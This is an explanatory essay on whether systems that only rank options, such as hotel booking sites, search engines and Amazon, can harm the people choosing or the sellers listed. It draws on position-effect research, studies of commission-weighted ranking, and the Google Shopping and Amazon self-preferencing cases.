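# Can AI Systems That Only Rank and Present Options Still Cause Harm?

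## What presentation-only systems do and why they are thought to be safe

A presentation-only system is software that scores, orders, filters or displays options and leaves the choice to someone else. Examples include hotel booking sites, search engines, news feeds and programs that sort job applications for a recruiter. Engineers and lawmakers have tended to treat such software as safer than software that decides or acts, reasoning that nothing happens until a person picks something. Several AI laws now classify systems partly by that distinction.

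Booking.com, for example, owns none of the hotels on its site and does not buy or resell rooms. It lists hotels for the city and dates a traveller enters, and makes no booking until the traveller clicks. The traveller's contract is with the hotel, which pays Booking.com a commission after the stay. The default order of the list is called "Our top picks". According to Booking.com's *How we work* (2025), hotels near the top need many clicks, many bookings, and many bookings that guests do not later cancel. The commission a hotel pays and the traveller's earlier behaviour on the site can also affect the hotel's place. Travellers can instead sort the list by price, review score or distance.

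The system that sets the order, or the firm running it, is the ranker. The traveller is the chooser.

### From a hundred thousand homes to one screen

A popular destination on Airbnb can have around 100,000 available homes, too many for the company's most complex model to score for every search. *Applying Embedding-Based Retrieval to Airbnb Search* (Abdool, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how three models divide the work. A fast retrieval model turns the search and each home into lists of numbers and keeps the homes whose numbers are closest to those of the search. A large neural network then scores each remaining home, and a third model arranges the highest-scoring homes as a set. Each model handles roughly a tenth as many homes as the one before it.

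Guests therefore cannot see most of the cutting, and the engineers have trouble checking it. Their logs generally record only the homes that guests saw, so they hold little evidence of good homes that never appeared. To test the retrieval model, the engineers replayed real searches and measured how many of the large network's top-ranked homes it had kept. This is a sensible engineering test, but it measures agreement between two models, so it cannot reveal a home that both undervalue.

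The score is usually a prediction about behaviour. *MERIT* (Quan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) scores hotels at Fliggy, a Chinese travel site, by multiplying the predicted chance that a traveller clicks on a hotel by the predicted chance that a click leads to a booking. If those chances are one in ten and one in twenty, the hotel scores 0.005. *E2E-GRec* (2025) outlines a general pipeline in which a final re-ranking step adjusts the order for business aims, including diversity, fairness and "monetization".

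The filters and photographs shown with a list of results can also be chosen by ranking. *SIFT* (2026) describes how Airbnb decides which filters to offer a guest. The model scores 31 amenities, such as a pool or wifi, along with numbers of beds, bedrooms and bathrooms. Each filter's score is the chance that the guest uses it multiplied by the chance of a booking if they do. *OptiCover* (2026) describes an engine that picks a listing's photograph. It removes poor or misleading pictures, keeps those that suit the search, and ranks those by predicted clicks, so the photograph may show the pool or the lake depending on which the guest is looking for.

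### The ladder of automation

The idea that showing options is a low level of automation comes from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job. At slightly higher levels, the computer works out the options, then suggests one that the person need not follow. At the highest level, the computer does everything.

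The best-known version of the scale appeared two decades later in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). On its second level the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, on the third it narrows them to a few, and on the fourth it suggests one. The fifth level is the first on which the computer carries anything out, and it needs a person's approval to do so. On higher levels the person at first has a limited time to object, then is only told about the action afterwards, and finally has no role. Another version, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, is even closer to a hotel list, because on its third level the computer "prioritizes alternative ways to do the task".

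This scale measures who has authority over the final decision, not how dangerous the system is. A person can make that decision even when the computer has shaped nearly everything that leads up to it. Parasuraman and his co-authors partly dealt with this by separating four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A hotel site automates almost all of the first two and leaves the last two to the traveller, a split that the single label "level three" hides. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

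Lower levels of automation don't always work better. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a laboratory control task in which people and computers who generated options jointly did significantly worse than either did alone. Automating the selection of options, which seems like a higher level of automation, reduced workload and made operators more aware of the situation, though it improved performance only slightly. The experiment measured how well people ran a system, not consumer harm, so we can't conclude much from it about hotel lists. But it is evidence against the assumption that less automation is always safer.

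There is also a difference of setting that I would be wrong to skip past.

A traveller with a phone has a few minutes and a list from a company with revenue targets, unlike the operator of an underwater arm, who had training, a camera on the work and the same aim as the machine's builders.

### The case for low risk

The argument for treating these systems as low risk is nonetheless good. A traveller who dislikes the first hotel can scroll past it with almost no effort, whereas software that books rooms by itself would already have charged the card. The other hotels stay on the list, and the traveller can bring them up by changing the sort order. The traveller also knows relevant facts that no model has, such as having a bad knee or a cousin who lives across town. Someone who books the wrong room can often cancel.

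Ranking also saves people time and attention when they compare options such as hotels. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, treat selection and ordering as part of what a platform provides. Airbnb's retrieval system raised the share of searches that ended in a booking in a test on live traffic. Bookings are the company's own measure of success, but guests usually book homes whose look they like. Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, cite research by Donnelly and colleagues in which some personalisation left all parties better off than a plain best-seller list would have.

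Some of these protections are thinner than they sound. On Booking.com the refund depends on the hotel's cancellation policy. In Expedia's *How our sort order works*, the company reserves the right to display only a range of the available options in busy destinations. Still, neither qualification sinks the argument. What matters more is that it depends on four factual premises, all of which researchers can test:

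1. The order of a list barely changes what people choose. If an option's place alone has a large effect on whether people choose it (a position effect), then the freedom to scroll down protects people less than it appears to.
2. The ranker's goal matches the chooser's. A ranker that earns more from some options than from others has a reason to put those higher.
3. Everyone sees the same list. When they do, travellers, journalists and regulators can compare notes and spot a bad one. Personalised lists make that much harder.
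4. A person reviews the list properly. This requires time, some knowledge of how the order came about, and a willingness to disagree with it.

The companies' own documents already give reason to doubt that their goals match their users'. Expedia may place hotels that pay it more above hotels with similar offers that pay it less. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (2023) uses 443,232 listing results that the authority collected in autumn 2020 from a large travel site, where hotels could join a programme that gave them a better rank in return for a higher commission. It reports that 37.1% of the hotels were in the programme but made up 85.5% of the listings on the first page. These figures make it hard to assume that the site and travellers share a goal, though they don't prove that travellers got worse hotels, since the hotels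 that pay may also be ones that guests like.

Users do not necessarily see the same list, either. Booking.com uses a traveller's past behaviour unless they have opted out, and Expedia may tailor results by earlier clicks, loyalty status and approximate location. Users also may not review the options properly. In guidance quoted by MoneySavingExpert (2019), British competition officials worried that travellers might think the default order was wholly in their interest, which would give them little reason to check.

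### Who can be harmed

These systems could most obviously harm the person choosing, who may pay more, end up with a room that suits them less, or waste an evening searching. Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) point out that the same systems that help people discover products can also manipulate their choices to their detriment.

The people and firms on the list can lose too, and the usual defence, that users are free to refuse any option, does not help them. A traveller's freedom to refuse a hotel does not protect the hotel. The hotel needs exposure, meaning the share of choosers' attention that it receives because of where the site shows it. Quan and colleagues describe a loop in hotel ranking in which past clicks and bookings earn a high place, and a high place brings more clicks and bookings, so a good hotel without much history struggles to reach a high place. Dependence on the platform makes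 this worse. In *Online video content creation* (2026), the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that platforms are essential to video creators and hold them partly captive. It warned platforms that the terms they set for creators, including terms on visibility, must not be unfair.

Platforms can use rankings to change how the businesses they list behave. Fliggy ranks hotels with a high "competitiveness" score higher, and hopes that hotels will respond by offering more rooms and lower prices. The score includes refused orders and picture quality, which a guest would care about, but also sales revenue and the number of rooms a hotel supplies to the site. In a live test the average score rose by 3.02%. This may well be good for travellers. The system also rewards or penalises hundreds of thousands of businesses, even though it makes no decisions for travellers.

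Third parties, such as a rival booking site, neither choose from the list nor appear on it. Franck and Peitz describe how a platform can penalise sellers for offering better terms elsewhere, which weakens competing ways to reach customers. Travellers who never use the platform may then also pay more.

### Compared with what?

A ranking harms someone if they would have done better under some other arrangement, so every claim of harm needs a comparison. Raw click counts don't provide this comparison. The top result gets more clicks, but Glick, Richards and colleagues (2014) note in *How Does Ranking Affect User Choice in Online Search?* that this could be because the search engine correctly predicted what people wanted or because people click on whatever comes first.

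No order is neutral, so there is no automatic baseline for judging a ranking. As the Danish authority observes, products have to appear in some order. A random order is useful in experiments because it separates the effect of an option's position from that of its quality, but it would make a very poor service. Sorting by price is transparent but ignores everything else about a room. Sorting by benefit to the chooser requires someone to estimate that benefit, and the ranker usually holds the data.

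Franck and Peitz give a simple formula that makes the disagreement precise. Let *v* be the estimated worth of an offer to the user, *p* its price, and α the weight that the ranker puts on price:

score = *v* − α*p*

Take three invented hotels, with amounts in euros per night.

| Hotel | Worth to the traveller | Price | Worth minus price | Commission at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside | 200 | 150 | 50 | 22.50 |
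| Old Town | 180 | 120 | 60 | 18.00 |
| Station | 120 | 80 | 40 | 12.00 |

With α at 0, the ranker ignores price and Lakeside comes first. With α at 1, the score equals what the traveller gains from the deal, and Old Town comes first. Above 1.5, price dominates the score and Station comes first. Each order can be defended. If the hotels have equal costs, setting α to 0 counts a euro gained by the hotel the same as a euro gained by the traveller, while setting it to 1 counts only the traveller's gain. Ranking by commission produces the same order as ranking by worth, so an auditor who finds Lakeside at the top cannot tell from the list alone which of the two the ranker used.

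The comparison also has to specify who can react. Suppose a site raises α from 1 to 2. If prices stay fixed, Station replaces Old Town at the top, and a traveller who takes the first hotel gains 40 euros instead of 60. But Old Town now has a reason to cut its price. If it cuts to 105 euros, it returns to first place and the traveller gains 75 euros. Franck and Peitz warn that an estimate that holds the market fixed and one that lets sellers adjust can differ on whether the same ranking rule helped or hurt people.

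## Why the order of a list changes what people choose

People click on an item in a list only if they look at it and then like what they see. The chance of a click is therefore the chance that people look at that position, multiplied by the chance that the item appeals to someone who has looked:

chance of a click = chance of examination × appeal

In the examination model, the chance that a visitor clicks on an option is the chance that they look at its position multiplied by the option's appeal. Suppose everyone looks at the first position in a list of hotels, 60% of visitors look at the second and 30% look at the third. A hotel with an appeal of 0.2, meaning that one in five people who notice it want to know more, would get clicks from 20% of visitors in first place, 12% in second and 6% in third, although the hotel itself hasn't changed. A much better hotel, with an appeal of 0.5, would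 get clicks from only 15% of visitors in third place, fewer than the weaker hotel would get in first.

For simplicity, the model assumes that the attention a position gets doesn't depend on what is in it, and that a hotel doesn't seem better just because it is high on the list. There is good reason to doubt the second assumption.

### Why click records mislead

Raw click counts depend on position as well as quality, so using them to measure quality can produce large errors. Suppose a site lists three hotels with appeals of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order. The table reuses the earlier invented chances that a user examines each position.

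| Position | Chance of examination | Clicks when the best hotel comes first | Clicks when the order is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 40% | 23.3% |
| Second | 0.6 | 12% | 14% |
| Third | 0.3 | 3% | 7% |

In the site's normal records, the top position gets about 13 times as many clicks as the third. Most of that gap comes from differences between the hotels in those positions, since visitors are only 3.3 times as likely to look at the top position as the third.

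Shuffling the list fixes this. Over many shuffles, each hotel appears in each position about a third of the time, so the average appeal is the same in every position (0.233) and any difference in clicks must come from position. Shuffling reveals only how often people look at one position relative to another, which is enough to measure position effects. It can't reveal how many people look at each position, because the clicks would be identical if half as many people looked at every position and every hotel were twice as appealing.

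An engineer who treated clicks as a measure of appeal would also underrate the third hotel, scoring it at 0.03, less than a third of its true appeal. A ranker trained on that score would keep the hotel at the bottom of the list.

### When it makes sense to stop looking

The examination model assumes that people pay less attention to items further down a list. Economists explain this with a model of sequential search that Martin Weitzman published in 1979. *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, by Fong and colleagues, adapts that model to online shopping. Shoppers can see some details of each product in the list, such as its price and photograph, but they have to open the product's page to see the rest, which takes time and effort.

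Each unopened product has a reservation value. This is how good the shopper's best find so far would have to be for opening one more page to be only just worth the trouble. If *c* is the cost of opening the page, *u* is what the product turns out to be worth and *z* is the reservation value, then *z* solves

*c* = expected value of max(*u* − *z*, 0)

The shopper's best strategy is to open pages in descending order of reservation value. The shopper stops once the best product found so far is worth more than the reservation value of every unopened page, and takes that product.

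Suppose an unopened hotel is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80 euros to a traveller, beyond its price. If opening its page takes effort the traveller values at 5 euros, the hotel's reservation value is 70, because a half chance of gaining 10 euros is worth 5. If the same hotel sits further down the list and reaching it takes effort valued at 10 euros, its reservation value is 60. A traveller who has already found a hotel worth 65 would open the page in the first case but not the second.

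The traveller who stops in this example is right to, since the expected gain from the hotel lower on the list is 7.50 euros and the effort costs 10. Position effects can therefore occur even when people choose carefully, so telling them to be more careful won't necessarily remove the effects.

### Expedia's shuffled hotels

The best-known evidence from a real shop comes from Expedia, which showed some travellers its normal ranking and others a random one. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) uses these records, which Expedia later released for a data-mining contest, to separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality. The data cover 166,036 hotel searches and about 4.5 million hotel listings across 788 destinations, from November 2012 to June 2013. About 31% of the searches returned hotels in random order.

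Ursu checked that the shuffled lists were really random. The share of searches with a random order stayed constant through the day, and travellers who saw random lists were planning very similar trips to those who saw Expedia's own ranking. Hotels near the top of Expedia's ranking had more stars, better reviews and higher prices, while hotel quality in the random lists was about the same from top to bottom.

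Travellers still clicked more at the top of the random lists. Ursu's dissertation of the same title (2016) reports that, after adjusting for the hotels' features, hotels in the first five positions had a click rate about 6 percentage points higher than hotels in position 21 or below. They also got more bookings. Rank changed which hotels travellers inspected, but among the hotels they had clicked on, it made no detectable difference to whether they booked.

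That second finding is a null result from a fairly small number of bookings, 3,930 in the random lists, so its precision matters. The estimates for single positions are very noisy, but the estimate of a steady trend down the list is much tighter. Over thirty places, the odds of booking a clicked hotel could change by at most about a tenth within the trend's margin of error, whereas the odds of a click fall by about three quarters.

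Under Expedia's normal ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click. The higher rate of bookings per click is more likely due to those hotels being better than to their position, but someone with only these records could easily conclude that a high rank makes people buy things they have already examined.

Ursu fitted a sequential search model to the random lists and found an average position effect of $1.92, roughly the dollar equivalent of the extra effort a traveller makes to look one place further down the list. Earlier studies without random ordering had estimated the effect at as much as $35. The average room in the data cost about $160 a night, so one place matters little, but hotels can easily be ten or twenty places apart.

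Every search in the released data includes at least one click, so travellers who glanced at the list and gave up are missing. Ursu notes that this may make searching appear to take less effort than it does. Expedia also included more searches that ended in a booking than a representative sample would, so total bookings can't be safely compared between the two kinds of list. Neither problem undermines the comparison between positions within the random lists. The age of the data is another limit, because many travellers now search on phones, which show fewer hotels at once.

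### What this gives the low-risk view

The Expedia results support part of the case for treating presentation-only systems as low risk. Travellers who opened a hotel's page seem to have judged it on what they found there, regardless of its position in the list. Travellers were also less sensitive to position than earlier research had suggested. And *The Power of Rankings* finds that ranking hotels by travellers' estimated preferences would benefit both travellers and the site.

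These results are consistent with order affecting the final choice, because a traveller has to open a hotel's page to book it. A ranking that changes which pages people open therefore also changes what they book. Suppose one in ten people who open a hotel's page book it, wherever it was listed. With the click rates from the opening example, the hotel gets 20 bookings from every thousand visitors when listed first and 6 when listed third. That is a 70% drop, even though people who open the page are equally likely to book in either case.

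How reassuring it is that order had no effect among the hotels people inspected also depends on how many they inspected, which was usually one. Ursu reports an average of 1.12 clicks per search, with two or more clicks in only 7% of searches. Travellers usually opened one hotel's page and then booked or left, rather than comparing several.

Travellers could have re-sorted the list, but most people don't. Ursu examined 2009 searches for Manhattan hotels on another travel site and found that travellers sorted or filtered the results in 32% of searches and looked only at the first page in 67%.

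### Effort or trust

People might ignore the bottom of a list because getting there takes effort, or because they expect the best options to be at the top, and both reasons produce the same behaviour. In the earlier example, raising the cost of opening a hotel's page from 5 to 10 euros cut its reservation value from 70 to 60. If the cost stays at 5 euros but the traveller thinks a hotel that far down has only a one in four chance of being worth 80 euros, its reservation value is also 60, and the traveller again ignores it.

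People may choose from the top of a list because they trust the ranking or because looking further takes effort. The reason matters once a ranker starts putting worse options at the top. People who trusted the ranking can learn from bad results and look elsewhere, but if effort is the obstacle, knowing about the manipulation doesn't make the lower options easier to reach.

Ursu argues that people click less on options lower in a list because reaching them takes more effort. The evidence comes from Expedia, which in most searches reserved positions 5, 11, 17 and 23 for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. An advertisement in position 5 pushed Expedia's fifth choice down to position 6. Travellers were less likely to click on a hotel when an advertisement had pushed it down. Ursu reasons that the advertisement should not have changed their opinion of the hotel, so the extra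 effort must explain the drop in clicks.

This assumes that travellers think in terms of Expedia's ranking and mentally skip the advertisement. Someone who only believed that things further down the page tend to be worse would also have clicked less.

Fong and colleagues raise a broader problem, which is that Expedia didn't tell travellers it had shuffled the hotels. People who had learned on other visits that the hotels at the top were better would have kept acting on that belief, and in the data their trust in the ranking would have looked like the effect of the effort it takes to search further down. Random ordering separates position from quality, but it can't by itself show whether position affects choices through trust or effort.

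They solved this by telling some people that the order was random. In the first of two online experiments, 961 participants chose from lists of ten products over ten rounds. Each product had a visible bonus, averaging 20 points, and a hidden one, averaging 40. Participants could spend one point to reveal a hidden bonus, and their pay depended on their points. One group saw random lists and was told so. The other two groups were not told how their lists were ordered. One of them saw random lists, and the other saw lists that put products with high hidden bonuses near the top.

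Even participants who knew the order was random clicked more on products at the top, so effort or attention explains part of the effect. For them, moving a product down one place reduced clicks by about as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible bonus. For the group whose lists put better products first, the equivalent was 0.55 points. That group's position effect was similar to the other groups' in the first round and grew with experience, as one would expect if people were learning to trust the list.

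Participants showed no sign of having brought such trust from other shopping sites. The two groups given random lists behaved alike, although only one knew the order was random. This is some evidence for Ursu's reading, though regular Expedia users have had far more practice with Expedia's list than these participants had with an unfamiliar experiment.

The second experiment tested what happens when a trusted list changes. It had 3,533 participants, twenty products per list and fifteen rounds. Some participants saw the better products near the top for ten rounds, and then the order became random without warning. They kept trusting the order, at least for a while. In the eleventh round they were just as likely to click on the first product as people whose lists still put better products near the top, and 50% more likely than people who had known all along that the order was random.

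Fong and colleagues used these results to simulate a platform that starts with a helpful order and later moves the two products with the worst hidden bonuses to the top. If the model treats all position effects as effort, shoppers lose 3.3% of their surplus (their points after search costs). If it separates effort from trust and lets shoppers learn, they lose 0.84%. Ignoring trust overstates the harm about fourfold. Both percentages look small partly because shoppers would still have earned about 60 points on average by picking a product blindly, so most of their surplus was never at risk.

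I would not rely heavily on the lower figure for real shopping. Participants discovered a hidden bonus as soon as they clicked, and a round took about 13 seconds. A traveller books a hotel a few times a year, learns what it is like weeks later, and never finds out about the hotels further down the list. Fong and colleagues also expect slower learning where quality is harder to judge. The experiment's manipulation was also crude, since it put the two worst products first. A platform that moved slightly worse hotels up a few places would give people much less to learn from.

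Higher stakes may not reduce position effects much either. When Fong and colleagues roughly quadrupled the expected rewards from searching, people searched more, but the position effects stayed the same.

Asking people whether they trust the order could also be misleading. After the second experiment, participants' stated beliefs about which positions paid best did not match their clicks. A regulator who relied on a user survey could miss a good deal of trust that shows up only in behaviour.

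Something similar happens with advertising. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* reports an experiment in a simulated online shop, where display ads changed people's beliefs about a product's price and quality even when the ads mentioned neither. Greater visibility still explained most of the ads' effect on searches and purchases. Visibility and changed beliefs therefore both influence choices, but how much each contributes on any particular site is an open question.

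### Which hotels gain most from a high position

Position effects also differ between items. Greminger (2021), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used Expedia's randomly ordered lists to estimate how much each hotel gains from moving up one place. On average, the move raised a hotel's chance of a click by 0.14 percentage points and its chance of a booking by 0.008 points. Both chances are low to begin with, averaging 4.39% for a click and 0.27% for a booking. Moving from the middle of a typical list to the top, about 13 places, raised the chance of a click by 1.82 points and the chance of a booking by about 0.10 points, each roughly 40% of the average.

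Moving up one place in the list helped cheaper hotels more. With other features held equal, the gain in clicks was 0.19 points for a hotel at the 10th percentile of price and under 0.07 for one at the 90th. The gain in bookings was about 80% smaller for the more expensive hotel. Hotels that travellers liked more for other reasons, such as better reviews, also tended to gain more.

Moving up a list brings more extra clicks to an appealing hotel than to an unappealing one, partly because position changes how many people look at a hotel, not how much they want it. In the examination model, moving from third place to first raises the chance that people look by 70 percentage points. This raises the click rate by 21 percentage points for a hotel with an appeal of 0.3, and by 3.5 points for one with an appeal of 0.05.

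This result makes it hard for a ranker to sell a poor, overpriced room by listing it first, because most people who notice the room will pass it over. A ranker that earns a share of the price also has to weigh the higher commission on expensive rooms against fewer bookings. But the same result means that good, cheap hotels have the most to lose from a low position, and travellers who never see them can't know what they missed. An audit that looks only for bad options at the top would miss good hotels placed low on the list.

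Greminger also questions how well the usual search model fits a long web page. That model assumes that people see the whole list at once and only have to decide which pages to open, but on a real site they must first scroll to find out which hotels are there. Greminger therefore models the effort of scrolling separately from the effort of clicking, and finds that this accounts better for the position effects in bookings. However, the data don't record how far anyone scrolled, and Greminger has to assume what travellers expected to find. Without a measure of those expectations, Greminger can't distinguish travellers who find scrolling tiresome from those who think the lower hotels aren't worth seeing.

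### When the whole list is in view

On a ballot paper, the list is often short, the voter can see all the names, and choosing the last one takes no more work than choosing the first. If position effects came only from scrolling, they should not appear on ballots.

Since 1975, California has used a randomly drawn alphabet to order the candidates for statewide offices, rotating the order from one assembly district to the next. The same candidate therefore appears first in some districts and lower in others for reasons unrelated to popularity, so researchers can test whether position itself affects votes. Ho and Imai (2008) used this lottery to study statewide elections from 1978 to 2002 in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*.

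| Type of race | Effect of being listed first |
|---|---|
| General election, major-party candidates | No detectable effect |
| General election, minor-party candidates | A statistically significant gain |
| Primary, major-party candidates | Generally 1 to 3 percentage points |
| Primary, minor-party candidates | Vote share may double |
| Nonpartisan race | About 3 percentage points |

The null result for major parties in general elections contradicted earlier studies that had found large effects. Together with the gains, it suggests that order matters most when voters have little other information to guide their choice. In a general election, voters who know which party they support can find its candidate anywhere on the ballot. In a primary, the party label doesn't help voters choose because all the candidates belong to the same party, and in a nonpartisan race there is no label.

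This is consistent with the Expedia results. Travellers stopped being influenced by position after they opened a hotel's page and learned a lot about the hotel, but voters learn almost nothing about a candidate from seeing a name on a ballot. So making every option visible isn't enough to remove a position effect if people still can't tell the options apart.

The size of the effect depends on the chooser as well as the list. A traveller who wants a particular hotel will probably find it even at number 20. Someone booking a first trip to an unfamiliar city is more likely to be influenced by the order, like a voter in a nonpartisan race. An average across all users can therefore hide a large effect on the people who know least.

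California rotates the order of candidates on the ballot so that each gets a turn at the top. Voters still favour the first name, but the advantage is shared among the candidates. A hotel site could rotate its listings too, though it would then no longer put the most suitable hotels first.

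## What happens when the ranker's goal differs from the chooser's

A hotel gets more bookings when a booking site ranks it near the top of a list. Travellers benefit if the top place goes to the hotel that suits them best. But hotels, not travellers, pay sites like Booking.com, so these sites have a reason to consider how much each hotel earns them when they rank the list.

### Adding the commission to the score

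In Franck and Peitz's scoring rule, worth minus α times price (*v* − α*p*), the choice of α decides whose money counts. Suppose a ranker gives weight λ to the guest's gain from a booking and the remaining weight to the hotel's gain, where *c* is what the room costs the hotel to provide:

λ(*v* − *p*) + (1 − λ)(*p* − *c*)

If every hotel has the same cost, this sorts hotels in the same order as *v* − α*p*, where α = 2 − 1/λ. α is 1 when all the weight is on the guest, which sorts hotels by the guest's surplus, *v* − *p*, and 0 when the weights are equal.

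Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) define bias using the same weighted sum. They call a ranking biased if no weighting of sellers' and consumers' interests would make it the best ranking. A ranking can therefore favour sellers without being biased in their sense, as long as sellers gain as much as possible from what consumers give up.

The formula still leaves out the site's own income. A simple extension adds the commission, *m*, with a weight β:

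score = *v* − α*p* + β*m*

Take three invented hotels, and set α to 1 so that the first two terms equal the guest's surplus.

| Hotel | Guest's surplus | Site's commission |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $15 |
| B | $30 | $34 |
| C | $40 | $18 |

Suppose that the hotels listed first, second and third get 50%, 30% and 20% of bookings, whichever hotels they are. As β rises, the order of the hotels changes three times.

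| Weight on commission (β) | Order | Guest's average surplus | Site's average commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.63 | A, C, B | $43 | $19.70 |
| 0.63 to 1.05 | A, B, C | $42 | $21.30 |
| 1.05 to 3.33 | B, A, C | $38 | $25.10 |
| Above 3.33 | B, C, A | $37 | $25.40 |

From the top row to the bottom one, guests lose $6 a booking and the site gains $5.70. Two thirds of the site's gain comes from the swap that puts B in first place instead of A. The last swap costs guests another dollar and earns the site 30 cents, so even a site that weighs its own gain more heavily than guests' losses might skip it. Guests would have trouble noticing these changes because all three hotels stay on the page and are worth booking.

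The example favors the greedy site by assuming that the site never loses a booking by showing a worse order. If the order B, C, A lost the site more than about 22% of its bookings, the site would earn less from it than from the order that is best for guests.

### Do worse rankings pay?

Greminger estimated the size of that penalty by fitting a model of scrolling and clicking to 11,467 Expedia searches with randomly ordered results. Greminger then designed one ranking to maximise the site's revenue and another to maximise travellers' welfare, and simulated travellers searching each list. The figures below compare each ranking with a random order.

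| | Expedia's own ranking | Revenue-based ranking | Consumer-based ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.40% | +10.54% | +5.88% |
| Number of bookings | +1.83% | +9.78% | +12.09% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.43% | +0.70% | −5.54% |
| Gain per traveller who books | $2.15 | $9.30 | $12.20 |

Travellers who booked gained about three quarters as much from the revenue-based ranking as from the ranking designed for them. The revenue-based ranking raised revenue almost entirely by producing more bookings, and the average price hardly changed, so a site that wants revenue has to show people hotels they like.

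Travellers in the simulation also did much better under the revenue-based ranking than under Expedia's real one. Taken at face value, this means that Expedia's imprecise ranking hurt its customers more than a precise ranking designed to raise revenue would have. But the comparison favours the designed rankings, because they were built with full knowledge of the simulated travellers' tastes, and Expedia's engineers didn't have that knowledge about real travellers.

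Greminger notes that Compiani and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the same data, finding that a revenue-maximising ranking would substantially lower consumer welfare. Greminger traces the disagreement to their search model, which leaves out scrolling and predicts too small a fall in bookings as hotels move down the page. That is a good reason to prefer Greminger's model, though the answer's heavy dependence on how one models scrolling is a little uncomfortable.

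Greminger also assumes that every hotel pays the same percentage of its price. Hotel B in the invented example offers guests the least and pays the site more than twice as much as A, which could easily happen if B had agreed to a higher rate. Hotels could agree to a higher rate in return for a better rank on the travel site that the Danish competition authority studied. Greminger says the trade-off in such cases would depend on how much travellers like the hotels that pay more. The reassuring result therefore applies to a site that charges every hotel the same rate, and is much weaker evidence about a site where hotels can pay for a better rank.

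### Recommendation power and how firms can use it

A magazine that reviews hotels can steer its readers, but hotels have plenty of other ways to reach them. A large booking site may be able to steer travellers and also control whether hotels reach them at all. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) use the title phrase for this combination. They compare a platform's ranking with the advice of an independent adviser, and list fifteen other objectives that could make the ranking differ from that advice. Some are benign, such as keeping the platform safe.

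In their paper on foreclosure and exploitation, Franck and Peitz discuss theories of harm, which are hypotheses about how a practice hurts competition and consumers. The simplest is that a platform steers users towards offers that earn it more, as the site does when it puts hotel B first. Steering can also hurt the hotels. If A and C respond by agreeing to pay $34 as well, all three hotels pay the same commission, so the order goes back to A, C, B and the site collects $34 on every booking. The hotels then pay more for the same ranking they started with, which gives them a reason to pass the cost on in their prices.

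A platform that sells its own products has a similar motive to favour them, because it keeps the whole profit on a sale instead of a commission. Economists and regulators call this practice self-preferencing. Franck and Peitz note that much of the policy debate has focused on it. They consider it important, but point out that similar effects can arise when a platform doesn't favour its own offer.

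Platforms that sell advertising can also profit from making their unpaid results worse. A seller will pay more for a sponsored place if it would get fewer sales without one. If a hotel would get 20 bookings from a sponsored place and 12 from its unpaid place, the sponsored place is worth 8 extra bookings. If the platform moves the unpaid listing down until it would get only 6, the sponsored place is worth 14 extra bookings, even though it still brings in 20.

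Sponsored results have displaced unpaid ones from some of the best positions. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) describes an Amazon search for baby wipes in which the first four results were advertisements. Amazon labels them, but the same paper cites survey evidence that almost half of Amazon's customers can't tell sponsored results from unpaid ones. None of this shows that Amazon made the unpaid results worse in order to sell more advertisements, which would require evidence about Amazon's decisions.

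In the most far-reaching theory, a platform that ranks a competing service lower takes away some of that service's visitors. Sellers then have less reason to join the competitor, so its selection shrinks and the service gets worse. An auditor who checks a few years later will find a poor service ranked low and may conclude that the ranking is accurate.

### Google Shopping

The European Commission's case against Google concerned a ranking of this kind. Comparison-shopping sites list the prices different shops charge for a product. Google had its own comparison service, and competing services got many of their visitors from Google's search results. The Commission found that Google displayed its own service in a prominent box, usually at or near the top of the page, while its algorithms pushed competing services down. On average, even the highest-ranked competitor appeared on the fourth page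 of results.

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominant position in search. Google argued that its shopping boxes improved the results for users. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024.

The effect of position on clicks was an important part of the Commission's reasoning. The Commission had to rule out that users ignored the competing services only because those services were less relevant, and it cited evidence that moving the top search result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Google's users could always turn to page four, but that did not clear Google, because the Commission was concerned with the services that had lost visitors.

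The case is much weaker evidence about what shoppers lost. The General Court accepted that the Commission could rely on potential effects on competition, without proving that any had occurred. It struck out the part of the decision about competition among general search engines, because the Commission had not shown even potential effects there, but left the fine unchanged. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Self-Preferencing Theories Need to Account for Exploitative Abuse* observes that authorities and courts usually treat self-preferencing as a way of excluding competitors. A ruling on that basis doesn't have to estimate how much more shoppers paid.

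### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells its own brands of batteries, paper towels and socks alongside those of other firms, and economists have tried to measure what shoppers lose from this. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the company in September 2023, alleging that it ranks its own products above others it knows to be better.

For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recruited frequent Amazon shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded their search results. The extension collected 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 people. Amazon's brands appeared in about a fifth of the searches. In those searches, the average position of Amazon's brands was 33, compared with 43 for other products.

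Within the same search, products from Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than others. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, because Amazon's brands were about 30% cheaper than similar products and had 68% more reviews. After adjusting for price, reviews, delivery and how well the product's title matched the search, the researchers still found an advantage of 3.8 places. Sponsored products had an advantage of about 6.6 places on the same measure. In other versions of the analysis, Amazon's advantage was between 30% and 60% of the sponsored one.

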